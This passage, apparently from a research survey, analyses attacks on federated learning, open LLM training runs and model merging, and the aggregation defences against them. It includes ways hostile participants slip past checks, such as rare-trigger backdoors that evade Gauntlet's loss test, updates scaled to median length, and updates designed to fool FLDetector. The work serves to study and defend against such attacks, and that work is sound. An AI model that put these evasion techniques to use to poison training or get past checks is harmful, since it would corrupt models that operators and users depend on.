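(For handwritten characters, the same paper elsewhere gives losses of about 5 points from corrupted data and 2 from arbitrary updates, so the individual figures are uncertain. On CIFAR-10, 0.01 per cent of 1,000 participants is a tenth of a participant, so the simulation presumably treated the share as a probability.)

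They conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. This is consistent with the theorem that one participant can set the average to any vector, because the theorem concerns rounds in which a Byzantine participant takes part, and sampling makes those rounds rare. With 50 participants per round and a Byzantine share of 0.01 per cent, a Byzantine participant is sampled about once in 200 rounds, or two or three times in the 500 rounds of the handwriting task.

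In the attack on plain averaging, Byzantine participants multiplied their update by a huge constant, such as 10²⁰, and Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a single such update prevents any further learning. The accuracies in the last column are high because they record the best accuracy the model reached at any point in training, which for this attack is presumably the accuracy shortly before the first Byzantine participant arrived. An operator could return to that model by saving and testing earlier versions, but would otherwise be left with a ruined one, so "converges with high accuracy" is too generous a description.

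Their case for simple defences is much stronger. Under norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point at realistic shares of Byzantine participants, and the same held in most settings at a share of 1 per cent. They also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of participants Byzantine, to see whether small errors would add up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than five points. The proofs about accumulating errors assume that Byzantine participants are present throughout, but at least 19 rounds in 20 of these runs had none, which left plenty of time to correct the model.

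With so little to defend against, how a rule performs when nobody attacks matters more. On CIFAR-10 with unevenly divided data and without attacks, averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6 per cent accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2, the geometric median 84.6, the coordinate-wise median 84.2, Bulyan 81.1 and Krum 46.9. Norm clipping also takes about as much computation as averaging, while Multi-Krum must compare 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round of 5,000 participants. Norm clipping has no convergence guarantee comparable to those of the other rules, but with 10 per cent of participants Byzantine, it withstood the attacks on the handwriting task better than the trimmed mean did. Limiting how many examples a participant may train on made corrupted data nearly harmless on the two image tasks, even under plain averaging.

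The study leaves out backdoors and assumes the operator can keep out fake accounts. Wang and colleagues needed 0.5 to 1 per cent of participants to plant backdoors on rare inputs, which is five to ten times the larger of the two estimates. Those estimates are inputs to the simulation, so its results cannot confirm them.

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round. Under plain averaging, the attack by Fang and colleagues did significant harm when 20 per cent of users were hostile, but none at shares below 2 per cent. Khan and colleagues present this as evidence that averaging is robust at scale. But at 2 per cent an average round contains one hostile user, who could in principle set the average to anything, so the result reflects the limits of this attack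 more than the robustness of averaging. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the size of recent ones, which may have softened sudden jumps.

### Seventeen defences under one protocol

The broadest comparison so far is *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025). They tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with similar or different data across participants and with one gradient step or several local steps per round, giving 2,040 combinations. Eight of the attacks are meant to wreck the model, and seven are meant to make it misclassify particular inputs, mostly through backdoors. The table shows results for plain averaging and twelve of the defences, averaged over the attacks of each kind and over all settings.

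| Rule | Accuracy under wrecking attacks: digits | CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks: digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
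| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Centered clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1 per cent on digits and 71.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. DnC ("divide and conquer") finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards those farthest out along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, keeps the main group, clips the updates in it and adds noise. Zhang and colleagues rank FLTrust, DnC, the median and FLAME highest against wrecking attacks, and FLAME highest against targeted ones. FLTrust had an advantage because its server held clean data from the same distribution as the participants' data.

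On digits, five of the classic robust rules did worse than the plain mean. The likely reason is the number of attackers, apparently 24 of 50 participants on digits and 4 of 20 on CIFAR-10. With 24 Byzantine participants, Krum's theorem requires at least 51 participants and Bulyan's requires 99. The trimmed mean and the median still have a guarantee, but it is very weak. Their robustness coefficients κ are 936 and 676, so the squared error may be hundreds of times the honest variance. On CIFAR-10, the coefficients are 2.7 and 7.1, and every rule in the table except bucketing beat the mean. This pattern agrees with the proofs, but the ranking of the rules does not, since the median did better than the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 despite having a larger κ.

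Bucketing's last place has a similar explanation. The benchmark tested it only in settings where, according to its own theory, it should fail. Buckets of two turn 20 updates into ten averages, of which four may be contaminated, but Krum needs at least eleven inputs to tolerate four contaminated ones. On digits, 24 of 25 averages may be contaminated.

Uneven data hurt almost every defence. With one gradient step per round on digits, accuracy under the median fell from 91.9 per cent when participants had similar data to 52.3 when their data differed, and under the trimmed mean from 72.6 to 39.8. FLTrust fell only from 95.4 to 88.3. The theory predicts this too, because the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²) drops below 24/50 once B² exceeds 0.083. Even slight differences in how honest gradients respond to the parameters could therefore remove any guarantee for a rule that uses only the updates.

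Other results depend on how the researchers configured the attacks. The small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues reduced average accuracy to 57.6 per cent on digits but only to 70.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, barely below accuracy without an attack. Its formula calculates the size of the shift from the numbers of participants and attackers. The shift is 1.43 standard deviations for 24 attackers among 50 participants, but only 0.16 for 4 among 20. Baruch and colleagues had used one standard deviation with a similar share of attackers. The benchmark therefore shows only that the attack's default setting is weak on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack needs manual tuning.

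The same caution applies to Krum's success against targeted attacks. The attacks' 9 per cent success rate is about what guessing among ten classes would produce, whereas Baruch and colleagues' disguised backdoor worked on 95 per cent of images. Many attackers in the benchmark trained on poisoned images without disguising the result, and some enlarged their updates, which makes them easy for Krum to exclude.

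No rule leads in all four columns, and an operator rarely knows which attack to expect. Khan and colleagues describe two methods in which the server learns the weights instead of using a fixed formula. Sageflow weights each update by how well the resulting model does on a small dataset at the server. SmartFL optimises the weights directly, one per participant, so with 100 participants the server fits 100 numbers rather than a million model parameters. Both methods depend on the server's data, as FLTrust does, so they too may give little weight to an honest participant whose cases are missing from those data.

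### How the choice of test decides the result

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers that propose defences and recorded how each paper tested its defence. About 30 per cent relied on the MNIST digits, half gave all participants data from the same distribution, and 40 per cent used one gradient step per round. About 40 per cent tried only simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 24 per cent simulated large populations of devices, and 4 per cent measured accuracy separately for each participant.

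To see how much these choices matter, they retested the trimmed mean with 20 per cent of participants hostile. Under federated averaging, the attack by Fang and colleagues barely affected accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy by up to 50 per cent. A defence tested only on MNIST may look good because the task is easy.

The training method made a large difference even on MNIST. With one gradient step per round over 2,000 rounds, the attack lowered accuracy from 96 to 81 per cent. Federated averaging, with carefully chosen settings, reached 98 per cent in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered it only to 96. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to faster training, which leaves an attacker fewer rounds. Zhang and colleagues also found untargeted attacks weaker when participants took several local steps, which fits the proof that local steps average out sampling noise. But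 most targeted attacks became stronger, because longer local training gives an attacker more opportunity to embed the backdoor.

Tests described as using "different data" vary widely in how they divide data among participants. Fang and colleagues sorted participants into one group per class, so everyone in a group has similar data. A common alternative draws each participant's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which leaves participants with unequal amounts of data and often without some classes. On a dataset of clothing images, the trimmed mean reached 84 to 89 per cent accuracy under either method when nobody attacked. Under attack, with the most uneven version of each, it reached 75 per cent with groups and 59 per cent with random mixes. A stronger attack, which recalculates its direction each round to suit the data, reduced accuracy with random mixes to 51 per cent.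 A hostile update stands out more among participants with similar data than when all participants differ from one another.

The two studies seem to disagree about simple attacks. Khan and colleagues warn that these make a defence look stronger than it is, but in the benchmark random noise and reversed updates were among the most damaging attacks on average. That average covers all the defences, including several that look for suspicious patterns and have little protection against very large vectors. An attack designed for a particular rule is a harder test of that rule. FLDetector, for example, predicts each participant's next update from its earlier ones and removes participants who deviate. Khan and colleagues designed updates that stay close to the prediction, and on handwritten characters the detector caught none of the attackers. A simulation can show in this way that a defence fails,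 but a rule that survives every attack in a benchmark may still fail against one designed for it.

### Small federations

The argument that attackers are rare does not apply to a federation of a few banks or hospitals. Every member takes part in every round, so sampling offers no protection, and a single member of a group of six is 17 per cent of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 such organisations whose customers supplied some corrupted data, and found no effect even under plain averaging. They did not test organisations that send arbitrary updates. They ruled these out by arguing that an intruder would have to break into a professionally run institution and stay there, or a member would have to breach its contract and risk prosecution.

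This argument about malice is reasonable, but it does not cover a miscalibrated scanner, mislabeled data or an honest hospital with unusual patients.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) examined these cases using medical data that keep their real divisions: heart disease in four hospitals, breast-cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions in six centres. With four hospitals, neither Krum nor Bulyan can tolerate even one Byzantine participant, because Krum requires at least five participants and Bulyan at least seven. The trimmed mean can still be used, but with four participants it is identical to the median, as the aircraft-engine study also found. With six participants, two of them Byzantine, Krum is again ruled out and the trimmed mean is again identical to the median.

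Malkani first measured how much the rules reduce performance when every participant is honest. The table gives results with equal weights and a server that guards against one Byzantine participant. The measures are accuracy for heart disease, the share of patient pairs whose order of survival the model predicts correctly, and accuracy averaged over the types of skin lesion.

| Rule | Heart disease (4) | Cancer survival (6) | Skin lesions (6) |
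|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 70.9% | 82.0% | 49.6% |
| Median | 72.8% | 79.2% | 44.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8% | 80.5% | 46.5% |
| Geometric median | 70.1% | 79.7% | 44.2% |
| Centered clipping | 73.4% | 81.9% | 49.4% |
| Multi-Krum | not valid | 81.2% | 48.0% |
| Krum | not valid | 69.0% | 23.2% |

Centered clipping again cost almost nothing, while Krum lost more than half the accuracy on skin lesions.

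The rules that down-weight outliers reduced the influence of whichever hospital's update lay farthest from the others. In the heart disease data this was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, which kept between about half and two-thirds of an equal share. In the skin lesion data it was the largest centre, which held 53 per cent of the images. Under the geometric median, that centre had 43 per cent of an equal share of influence, while the smallest centre had 1.67 times its share, and accuracy on the smallest centre's own patients rose from 76.6 to 91.3 per cent. The honest participant that loses influence is therefore not always a small hospital, and may be the one with the most data.

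Weighting hospitals by their amount of data can let one hospital determine the result. A weighted median returns the value at which the sorted updates reach half the total weight. If one hospital has 53.4 per cent of the weight, that value is always its own. The geometric median fails in the same way. Even when every hospital was honest, the shared model was in effect the largest hospital's model, and accuracy at the second-largest fell to 43.1 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent under weighted averaging. The five smaller hospitals could have left the federation and lost less than one point. This failure follows from the proofs, because the bound for the geometric median is on weight, so counting participants alone does not detect it.

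Malkani then simulated an attack by each hospital and compared the result with a run in which that hospital was absent. This comparison separates the loss of the hospital's honest data from the harm done by its updates. The table shows changes in percentage points when the largest hospital attacked, and omits the small-shift attack.

| Rule | Heart disease: absence | Heart disease: attack | Skin lesions: absence | Skin lesions: attack |
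|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Geometric median | −15.0 | −1.4 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Centered clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Weighted median | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Weighted geometric median | −5.3 | −9.0 | −14.6 | −19.5 |
| Weighted centered clipping | −3.1 | −11.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |

With equal weights, the robust rules stopped most of the attack, and the absence of the hospital's data caused the larger loss. The "absence" columns also show what a federation would lose if a rule wrongly excluded an honest hospital completely. With data-based weights, the attacks did far more damage. A trimmed mean that discards values by counting participants before it applies the weights limited the damage from the largest skin centre to 3.0 points.

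Averaged over all attackers and attacks, robust rules with equal weights reduced the loss on skin lesions from 9.4 points to between 2.2 and 5.5. They hardly helped on heart disease, where accuracy was 64.3 per cent under the plain mean and between 64.1 and 65.0 per cent under the robust rules. One Byzantine hospital in four is within the theoretical limit only if B² is below 2, and these hospitals may differ more than that. The averages also don't show how individual hospitals fared. On heart disease, a shift of one standard deviation had almost no effect on the worst-served honest hospital under the plain mean, but lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points under the median.

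These experiments used only linear models, one of them on top of a fixed image network, so they provide little evidence about how unevenly participants would fare with a large network. They also assumed that every hospital's patient count was correct, so they did not test what happens when a hospital overstates its count, and therefore its weight.

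## Public training runs with open participation

In a few recent language-model training runs, strangers could join over the internet and contribute computing power, whereas hospitals that train a model together usually know one another. Earlier training runs over the internet, such as the one for the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1, accepted only approved participants. The three open runs described here control which updates enter the average and then take an ordinary mean, rather than using Krum, a median or a trimmed mean.

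Operators of public training runs have two advantages over the server in a medical federation. They can test an update on the training text because it is public. Participants also draw their text from the same collection, so honest updates differ much less than those of hospitals with different patients.

### Gauntlet: testing updates on text

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that scores participants and pays them in cryptocurrency tokens. Anyone can register, without approval or identification. A machine called a validator does the scoring. Each round works as follows:

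1. Each participant receives its own portion of text, trains on it (and on more text if it wants to), and publishes a compressed update within a short time window.
2. The validator runs quick checks on many participants. An update must arrive on time and in the right format. The participant also sends a few of its current parameters, which show whether its copy of the model is more than about three steps away from the validator's. Each failed check multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row leave 24 per cent of it.
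3. The validator picks a few participants at random and measures how much each one's update lowers the model's loss on a random sample of text.
4. It ranks these participants by the result and adjusts their long-term ratings, much as a chess federation does after a tournament.
5. It repeats the loss test on the text assigned to each participant. If the update helps more on the assigned text than on the random text, a running score for that participant moves towards 1. Otherwise it moves towards −1.
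6. It multiplies the rating by the running score. The 15 participants with the highest products each get a weight of 1/15 in the average, and the others get none.

For an update $v_i$ and a sample of text D, the measured improvement is

$$s_i(D) = L(w;D) - L(w+\beta\,\text{sign}(v_i);D),$$

where L is the loss, β is a small step size, and sign replaces every positive entry of the update with 1 and every negative entry with −1. The validator uses signs because the shared model also moves by the sign of the average. The long-term rating is necessary because improvements vary a lot between rounds, even for a participant that behaves the same way throughout.

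Suppose the loss is 3.000 before an update, and the update lowers it to 2.990 on random text and 2.985 on the participant's assigned text. The participant's running score rises because the improvement is larger on the assigned text (0.015) than on random text (0.010). If another participant copies the update, it helps no more on the copier's own assigned text than on random text, so the copier's running score stays near zero, as does the product of that score and the rating. Unlike the robust rules, Gauntlet can distinguish a copy from the original because it tests each update on the text assigned to the participant who submitted it.

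The test checks whether an update lowers the loss on trusted data, regardless of how far the update is from the others. A strongly divergent update that lowers the loss can therefore enter the average, whereas Krum would reject it. FLTrust also relies on trusted data, but it compares the direction of an update with that of the server's own update and does not measure the update's effect on the model.

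The loss test has several gaps. In the live run, validators could test only five participants per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates averaged each round had no loss test. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant with a good record could do damage with a single bad update before its score falls, and that some malicious behaviour may go undetected. A backdoor could go undetected, for example, if its trigger phrase occurs once in a billion words, because a small random sample will almost never contain the phrase and the update can lower the loss on everything else.

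Multiplying an entire update by 1,000 does not change any of its signs, so the improvement measured by the formula stays the same. In the average, however, that update would outweigh the other 14 and determine nearly every sign of the result. Gauntlet therefore rescales all updates to the same length before averaging them. Lidin and colleagues chose rescaling partly because many of the more sophisticated robust rules add considerable overhead or slow down training.

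Payment rises with the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score in the group. This encourages someone with ten graphics processors to run one strong participant instead of ten weak ones, but it does not discourage a saboteur who is indifferent to payment from using many identities.

The live run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. The model scored 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2 per cent on three standard language tests. A model trained centrally for the same number of steps scored 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9 per cent. The comparison is loose, because participants could use as much text as they liked and the total is known only to be between 100 and 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

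This result shows that open participation did not ruin the model, but it does not show how many participants tried to ruin it. Lidin and colleagues report that equalising the lengths greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine participants, but they give no figures. In a controlled simulation, they tested the rating on three participants, none of them hostile: an ordinary one, one that trained on twice as much text, and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The rating separated them correctly. Fang and colleagues tested a similar loss check against planted attackers, and it worked against only some of the attacks.

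### Covenant-72B and the median length

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet in training a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Each participant needed at least eight high-end data-centre processors. At least 70 different participants contributed during the run. Contributions from at most 20 participants could be averaged at a time. On average, 24.4 participants were active and 16.9 of them were included.

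In this run, participants took 30 local training steps per round. A participant who takes more or larger steps usually sends a longer update. The run therefore scaled updates relative to their median length, so that no participant could dominate by sending a long update. The seven-participant example shows the effect of scaling every update to exactly the median length, which is 1.05 in each row of the table.

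| Both Byzantine participants send | Plain mean | Mean after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.05 |
| −10 | −2.14 | 0.45 |
| −1.05 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Scaling stops the two large updates from reversing the result. But sending −1.05, which is already the normal length, has the same effect as sending −10, and scaling does nothing to correct it. The honest mean is 1.0, so the error is 0.55. The coordinate-wise median would have returned 0.9. (If the server only shortened long updates and left short ones alone, the last two results would be 0.37.)

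With many parameters, updates of normal length can do more damage than their number suggests. Suppose 17 participants all send updates of length 1, and any two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The honest updates partly cancel, so the sum of h of them has a length of only

$$\sqrt{h+0.1\,h(h-1)}.$$

Hostile participants can all send the same vector, pointing directly opposite the sum of the honest updates, so their vectors don't cancel one another. In a group of 17, one hostile participant shortens the training step by about a fifth. Five nearly cancel the step, because the sum of the 12 honest updates has a length of 5.02. Six reverse it, even though the other 11 participants are honest.

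The loss test should catch such reversed updates, because they make the model worse. It is a much weaker defence against a backdoor update of normal length, for the same reason as in the smaller run. The experiments with norm clipping showed that some backdoors need only short updates.

Compression also makes the classical rules hard to use here. To save bandwidth, each participant sends only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096, and the rest count as zero. If 17 participants contribute, a coordinate-wise median is zero for every parameter that fewer than nine of them sent. The median would discard most of the information unless the participants' selections overlapped heavily. The mean loses much less, because each participant keeps the values it did not send and adds them to later updates.

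The finished model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on some other tests. These results are evidence that no participant ruined the model's general ability.

About 24.4 participants were active per round, and 16.9 of them entered the average. The difference of about 7.5 is not a count of hostile or faulty participants, because Lidin and colleagues set up the run so that there would always be spare participants to replace any that left. They also mention failed checks, low-quality updates and suspected copying as reasons for exclusion.

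### Agora: checks at the door

Both Gauntlet runs required every participant to hold the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that splits the model's layers into consecutive stages, each small enough for a consumer graphics card. Pluralis Research built the system and used it to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. During the run, 330 outside machines contributed, with about 60 connected at a time.

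The model had seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last on its own machines, and outsiders could join the five in between. Each of those five had four Pluralis machines and about 12 outside ones. All the machines in a stage held copies of the same layers and trained them on different text. Every 20 steps, they averaged 5 per cent of their parameters, in rotation, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

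This average is an ordinary mean weighted by the number of training examples, as in federated averaging. In the published algorithm, each machine counts its own examples. Blanchard and colleagues' result therefore implies that a machine able to send any values could set the averaged parameters to anything.

Agora's protection is meant to prevent machines from sending arbitrary values. A central service, the Authorizer, admits participants after checking their hardware, connection and identity, and whether they run an unmodified copy of the software. It then issues a short-lived signed credential, and other machines refuse connections without one. The operator expels a participant by declining to renew its credential. Outside machines may still crash or disconnect, but they cannot send false results unless someone gets around the software check, in which case nothing in the averaging step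 limits the damage.

Several other measures deal with faults:

- Only Pluralis machines compute the averages, so an outside machine cannot spoil a round by disconnecting halfway through.
- Each machine runs a monitor that shuts it down if its gradients contain invalid values or if it fails two of its last three averaging rounds. This removes copies that have drifted, but a hostile owner could presumably disable it if the software check failed.
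- A machine that joins with outdated parameters has zero weight in the average for 500 steps. For the first 400 it only absorbs the others' values, and for the next 100 it also processes text to prepare its optimiser.

The last measure deals directly with diverged copies. Avraham and colleagues found that most newcomers had outdated parameters because downloading them took so long. A stale copy would have moved the average back toward earlier parameters, so Agora brings the copy close to the others before it can influence the average. This is possible because the cause of the difference is known, whereas the cause of an unusual update in federated learning usually is not.

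During the run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. In many averaging rounds, at least one machine failed completely to average its parameters. A large group of machines left at once around step 40,000, which disturbed the training loss, but the loss recovered within a few thousand steps and ended at 2.41. Avraham and colleagues also ran a centralised comparison with the same model and compression for the first 27,000 steps, and its loss was only slightly lower.

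There is much less evidence of hostile behaviour. The Authorizer received 3.3 million requests to join, from 612 internet addresses, and rejected 99.98 per cent of them. Nearly all the rejected requests were malformed or arrived when the run was full. Fewer than one in 200 failed for other reasons, which included modified software, outdated versions, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens, all counted together.

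Avraham and colleagues also tested the averaging step by deliberately disconnecting machines. When they removed up to five outside machines during a round, more than 90 per cent of the data still got through, and later rounds were normal. These tests did not include attackers. An attacker's machine can send plausible but false values, which, unlike a disconnection, leave no gap for the other machines to detect.

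### Why splitting the layers leaves nothing to compare

Krum and the median compare changes to the same d parameters. In a split model, participants also send each other intermediate results. The machine in stage 2 turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to stage 3. After the last stage computes the loss, gradients with respect to these activations travel back through the stages.

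Activations from different machines cannot be merged. Those from stage 2 and stage 3 describe different steps of the calculation. Two machines in stage 2 produce the same kind of vector, but for different texts, so their vectors should differ. The median of the activations for a recipe and a court judgment is not a valid input for either text. Stage 3 needs the actual result for each text, and a corrupted result also corrupts the output of every honest machine later in the sequence.

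One could have two machines process the same text and compare the results, but this halves the speed of training.

### SENTINEL: comparing with a running average

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose a cheaper check. Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages and inspect everything that passes. For each stage s, they keep a running average of the activations,

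$$m_t = \beta\,m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t,$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the mean of the activations that the stage's machines produced at step t, and β is 0.9 (for gradients, a separate average uses 0.8). The check works like this:

1. For the first 1,000 steps, only honest machines take part, so that the verifiers can learn how much normal activations vary.
2. After that, the verifiers measure how far each new vector is from the running average in four ways, including the average difference per entry and the share of entries with the opposite sign.
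3. They flag a vector if any of these distances is far outside its recent range, and leave it out of the running average.
4. They ban a machine after five violations, or immediately if a distance is more than 100 times the limit. A machine can work off a violation with 100 clean steps.
5. When they flag a machine, they tell the verifiers of later stages not to blame the machines that received its output.

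When Dolatabadi and colleagues dropped the running average and compared vectors only with the current mean, three-quarters of the machines they banned were honest, and training failed.

These figures come from tests with planted attackers, not from the public runs. In the main test, 128 machines trained a model with 600 million parameters, and a quarter of the machines in each attacked stage were hostile. The table gives some of the results, where "caught" is the share of hostile machines that the verifiers banned. A lower loss is better, and the loss without an attack was 3.82.

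| What hostile machines sent | Caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations: values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations: added noise | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: random values | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients: noise disguised as normal variation | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients: sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
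| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have wrecked training but missed some of the milder ones altogether. It probably missed reversed gradients because gradients for different texts point in many directions, so their running average is close to zero, and a vector and its opposite are then equally far from it. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks small enough to escape detection do little harm, and they prove that the remaining error grows in proportion to the detection threshold. But the harm is not negligible, since a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 16 per cent less probability.

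Results for larger models were mixed. On a model with 4 billion parameters, trained across 176 machines, the verifiers caught 69 per cent of the hostile machines, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, they caught none of the machines that added noise to their activations. When hostile machines sent old activations instead, the verifiers caught all of them, but five of every eight machines they banned were honest.

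SENTINEL needs an honest majority in every stage, which is harder to ensure than an honest majority overall. The main test used 16 stages of eight machines, with two hostile machines in each attacked stage. If 32 hostile machines had instead been assigned to the 128 places at random, at least one stage would have had four or more of them about nine times in ten. Random placement becomes safer as stages get larger. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a bound under which 16 stages of 100 machines would all keep an honest majority with 99 per cent probability, even if about 30 per cent of all the machines were hostile.

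SENTINEL does not cover backdoors or participants who cheat when the copies of a stage average their parameters. The classical rules can be used for that averaging, because machines in the same stage hold the same layers. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried this with three hostile machines in every eight, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.83 to 3.87 with Krum and 3.88 with Bulyan. Eight machines are too few for either rule's guarantee, since tolerating three Byzantine participants requires at least nine machines for Krum and 15 for Bulyan. In addition, the hostile machines corrupted activations and their gradients, so the test did not include attacks on the parameter averaging that Krum and Bulyan are meant to protect.

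## Experiments on merging separately fine-tuned models

Developers also merge versions of the same public model that different people have separately fine-tuned for different purposes, combining their parameters into one model without further training. Song and Zheng (2026) report in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that such merged models have reached top positions on public leaderboards.

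The simplest method is to average the differences between each copy and the common base model. If the base has parameters $w$ and copy $i$ has $w_i$, its update is again $v_i = w_i - w$ (merging research calls this a task vector), and the merged model is

$$w_{\text{merged}} = w + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i.$$

With λ = 1/n, this is one round of equally weighted federated averaging with very long local training. "Task arithmetic" uses the same formula with a different λ, such as the fixed value of 0.3 in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024).

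The common base matters for the same reason as the common starting point in federated averaging. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for two copies, in which the loss of their average exceeds the average of their losses by at most

$$\frac{L}{8}\,\|w_1-w_2\|^2,$$

where L is the largest curvature of the loss. Two copies that have each moved a distance of 1 from the base, in perpendicular directions, have a squared distance of 2. If one of them has moved by 30 instead, the squared distance is 901 and the bound is about 450 times as loose. The merge may still turn out well, since this is only an upper limit.

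### One distant copy among ten

Take an invented example with ten copies. Nine have moved away from the base by a length of 1, and the tenth by 30, all in unrelated (perpendicular) directions. Averaging multiplies every update by one tenth, so the tenth copy contributes 3.0. Each of the others contributes 0.1, and together they contribute only

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{9} = 0.3,$$

because perpendicular vectors do not reinforce one another. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the outlier's update and 0.03 with each of the others. In parameter space, then, one strongly diverged copy does dominate a plain merge. Whether it also dominates the behaviour is less certain, because averaging has cut the outlier's own update to a tenth as well.

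Scaling every update to length 1 before averaging reduces the outlier's part in the average to 0.1. The Covenant-72B run similarly scaled updates to their median length. The next table compares scaling to length 1 with other rules. The figures for the first coordinate-wise median assume that the copies have many parameters and that every copy has changed all of them by normally distributed amounts.

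| Rule | Movement along the outlier | Along the other nine together |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Average after scaling to length 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Geometric median | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median, all parameters changed | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median, each copy changed different parameters | 0 | 0 |

Krum would exclude the outlier, but it would return one of the nine ordinary copies unchanged, so the "merged" model would lack the skills of the other eight.

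Updates can reasonably be assumed perpendicular only if the copies were fine-tuned on different tasks. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reports cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.56 between image classifiers fine-tuned on the same task. If the nine ordinary copies were that similar, their combined contribution would be 0.70 instead of 0.3, still less than a quarter of the outlier's 3.0.

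### When the median returns the base model

The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. If each of the ten copies has changed only its own tenth of the parameters, then for every parameter, nine of the ten changes are zero. The median change is therefore zero, and the merged model is the base model. A trimmed mean that discards one value at each end gives the same result, so both rules remove the outlier's changes along with everything the nine honest copies have learned.

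Fine-tuning usually changes most parameters at least slightly, so real copies are not this neatly separated. But some merging methods first set all but the largest entries of each update to zero. If ten copies each kept a random fifth of their entries, with random signs, the median would be zero for more than 99 per cent of the parameters.

The robustness guarantees do not rule out this erasure. A rule's squared error may be as large as its coefficient κ times the variance of the honest updates, and with one Byzantine copy among ten, no rule can have a κ below 1/8. Nine perpendicular updates of length 1 have a variance of 8/9 and a mean of length 1/3. Even the best conceivable rule may therefore have an error of

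$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}\times\tfrac{8}{9}} = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

which is the full length of the honest mean. Returning the base model satisfies that guarantee.

The guarantee is more useful when the copies are fine-tuned for the same task. With a cosine similarity of 0.55, the honest mean has a length of 0.77 and the best possible bound on the error is 0.22. Robust rules therefore suit merging several attempts at one task much better than merging specialists, which are merged because they differ.

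### The sign vote in TIES-merging

Median-type rules seem to play little part in model merging. The most familiar method with something like a majority rule is TIES-merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes it in three steps:

1. In each layer, keep only a fixed percentage of each update's entries, those with the largest size, and set the rest to zero.
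2. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries from all copies, with their weights. The sign of this sum is the elected sign.
3. Average only the entries that have the elected sign.

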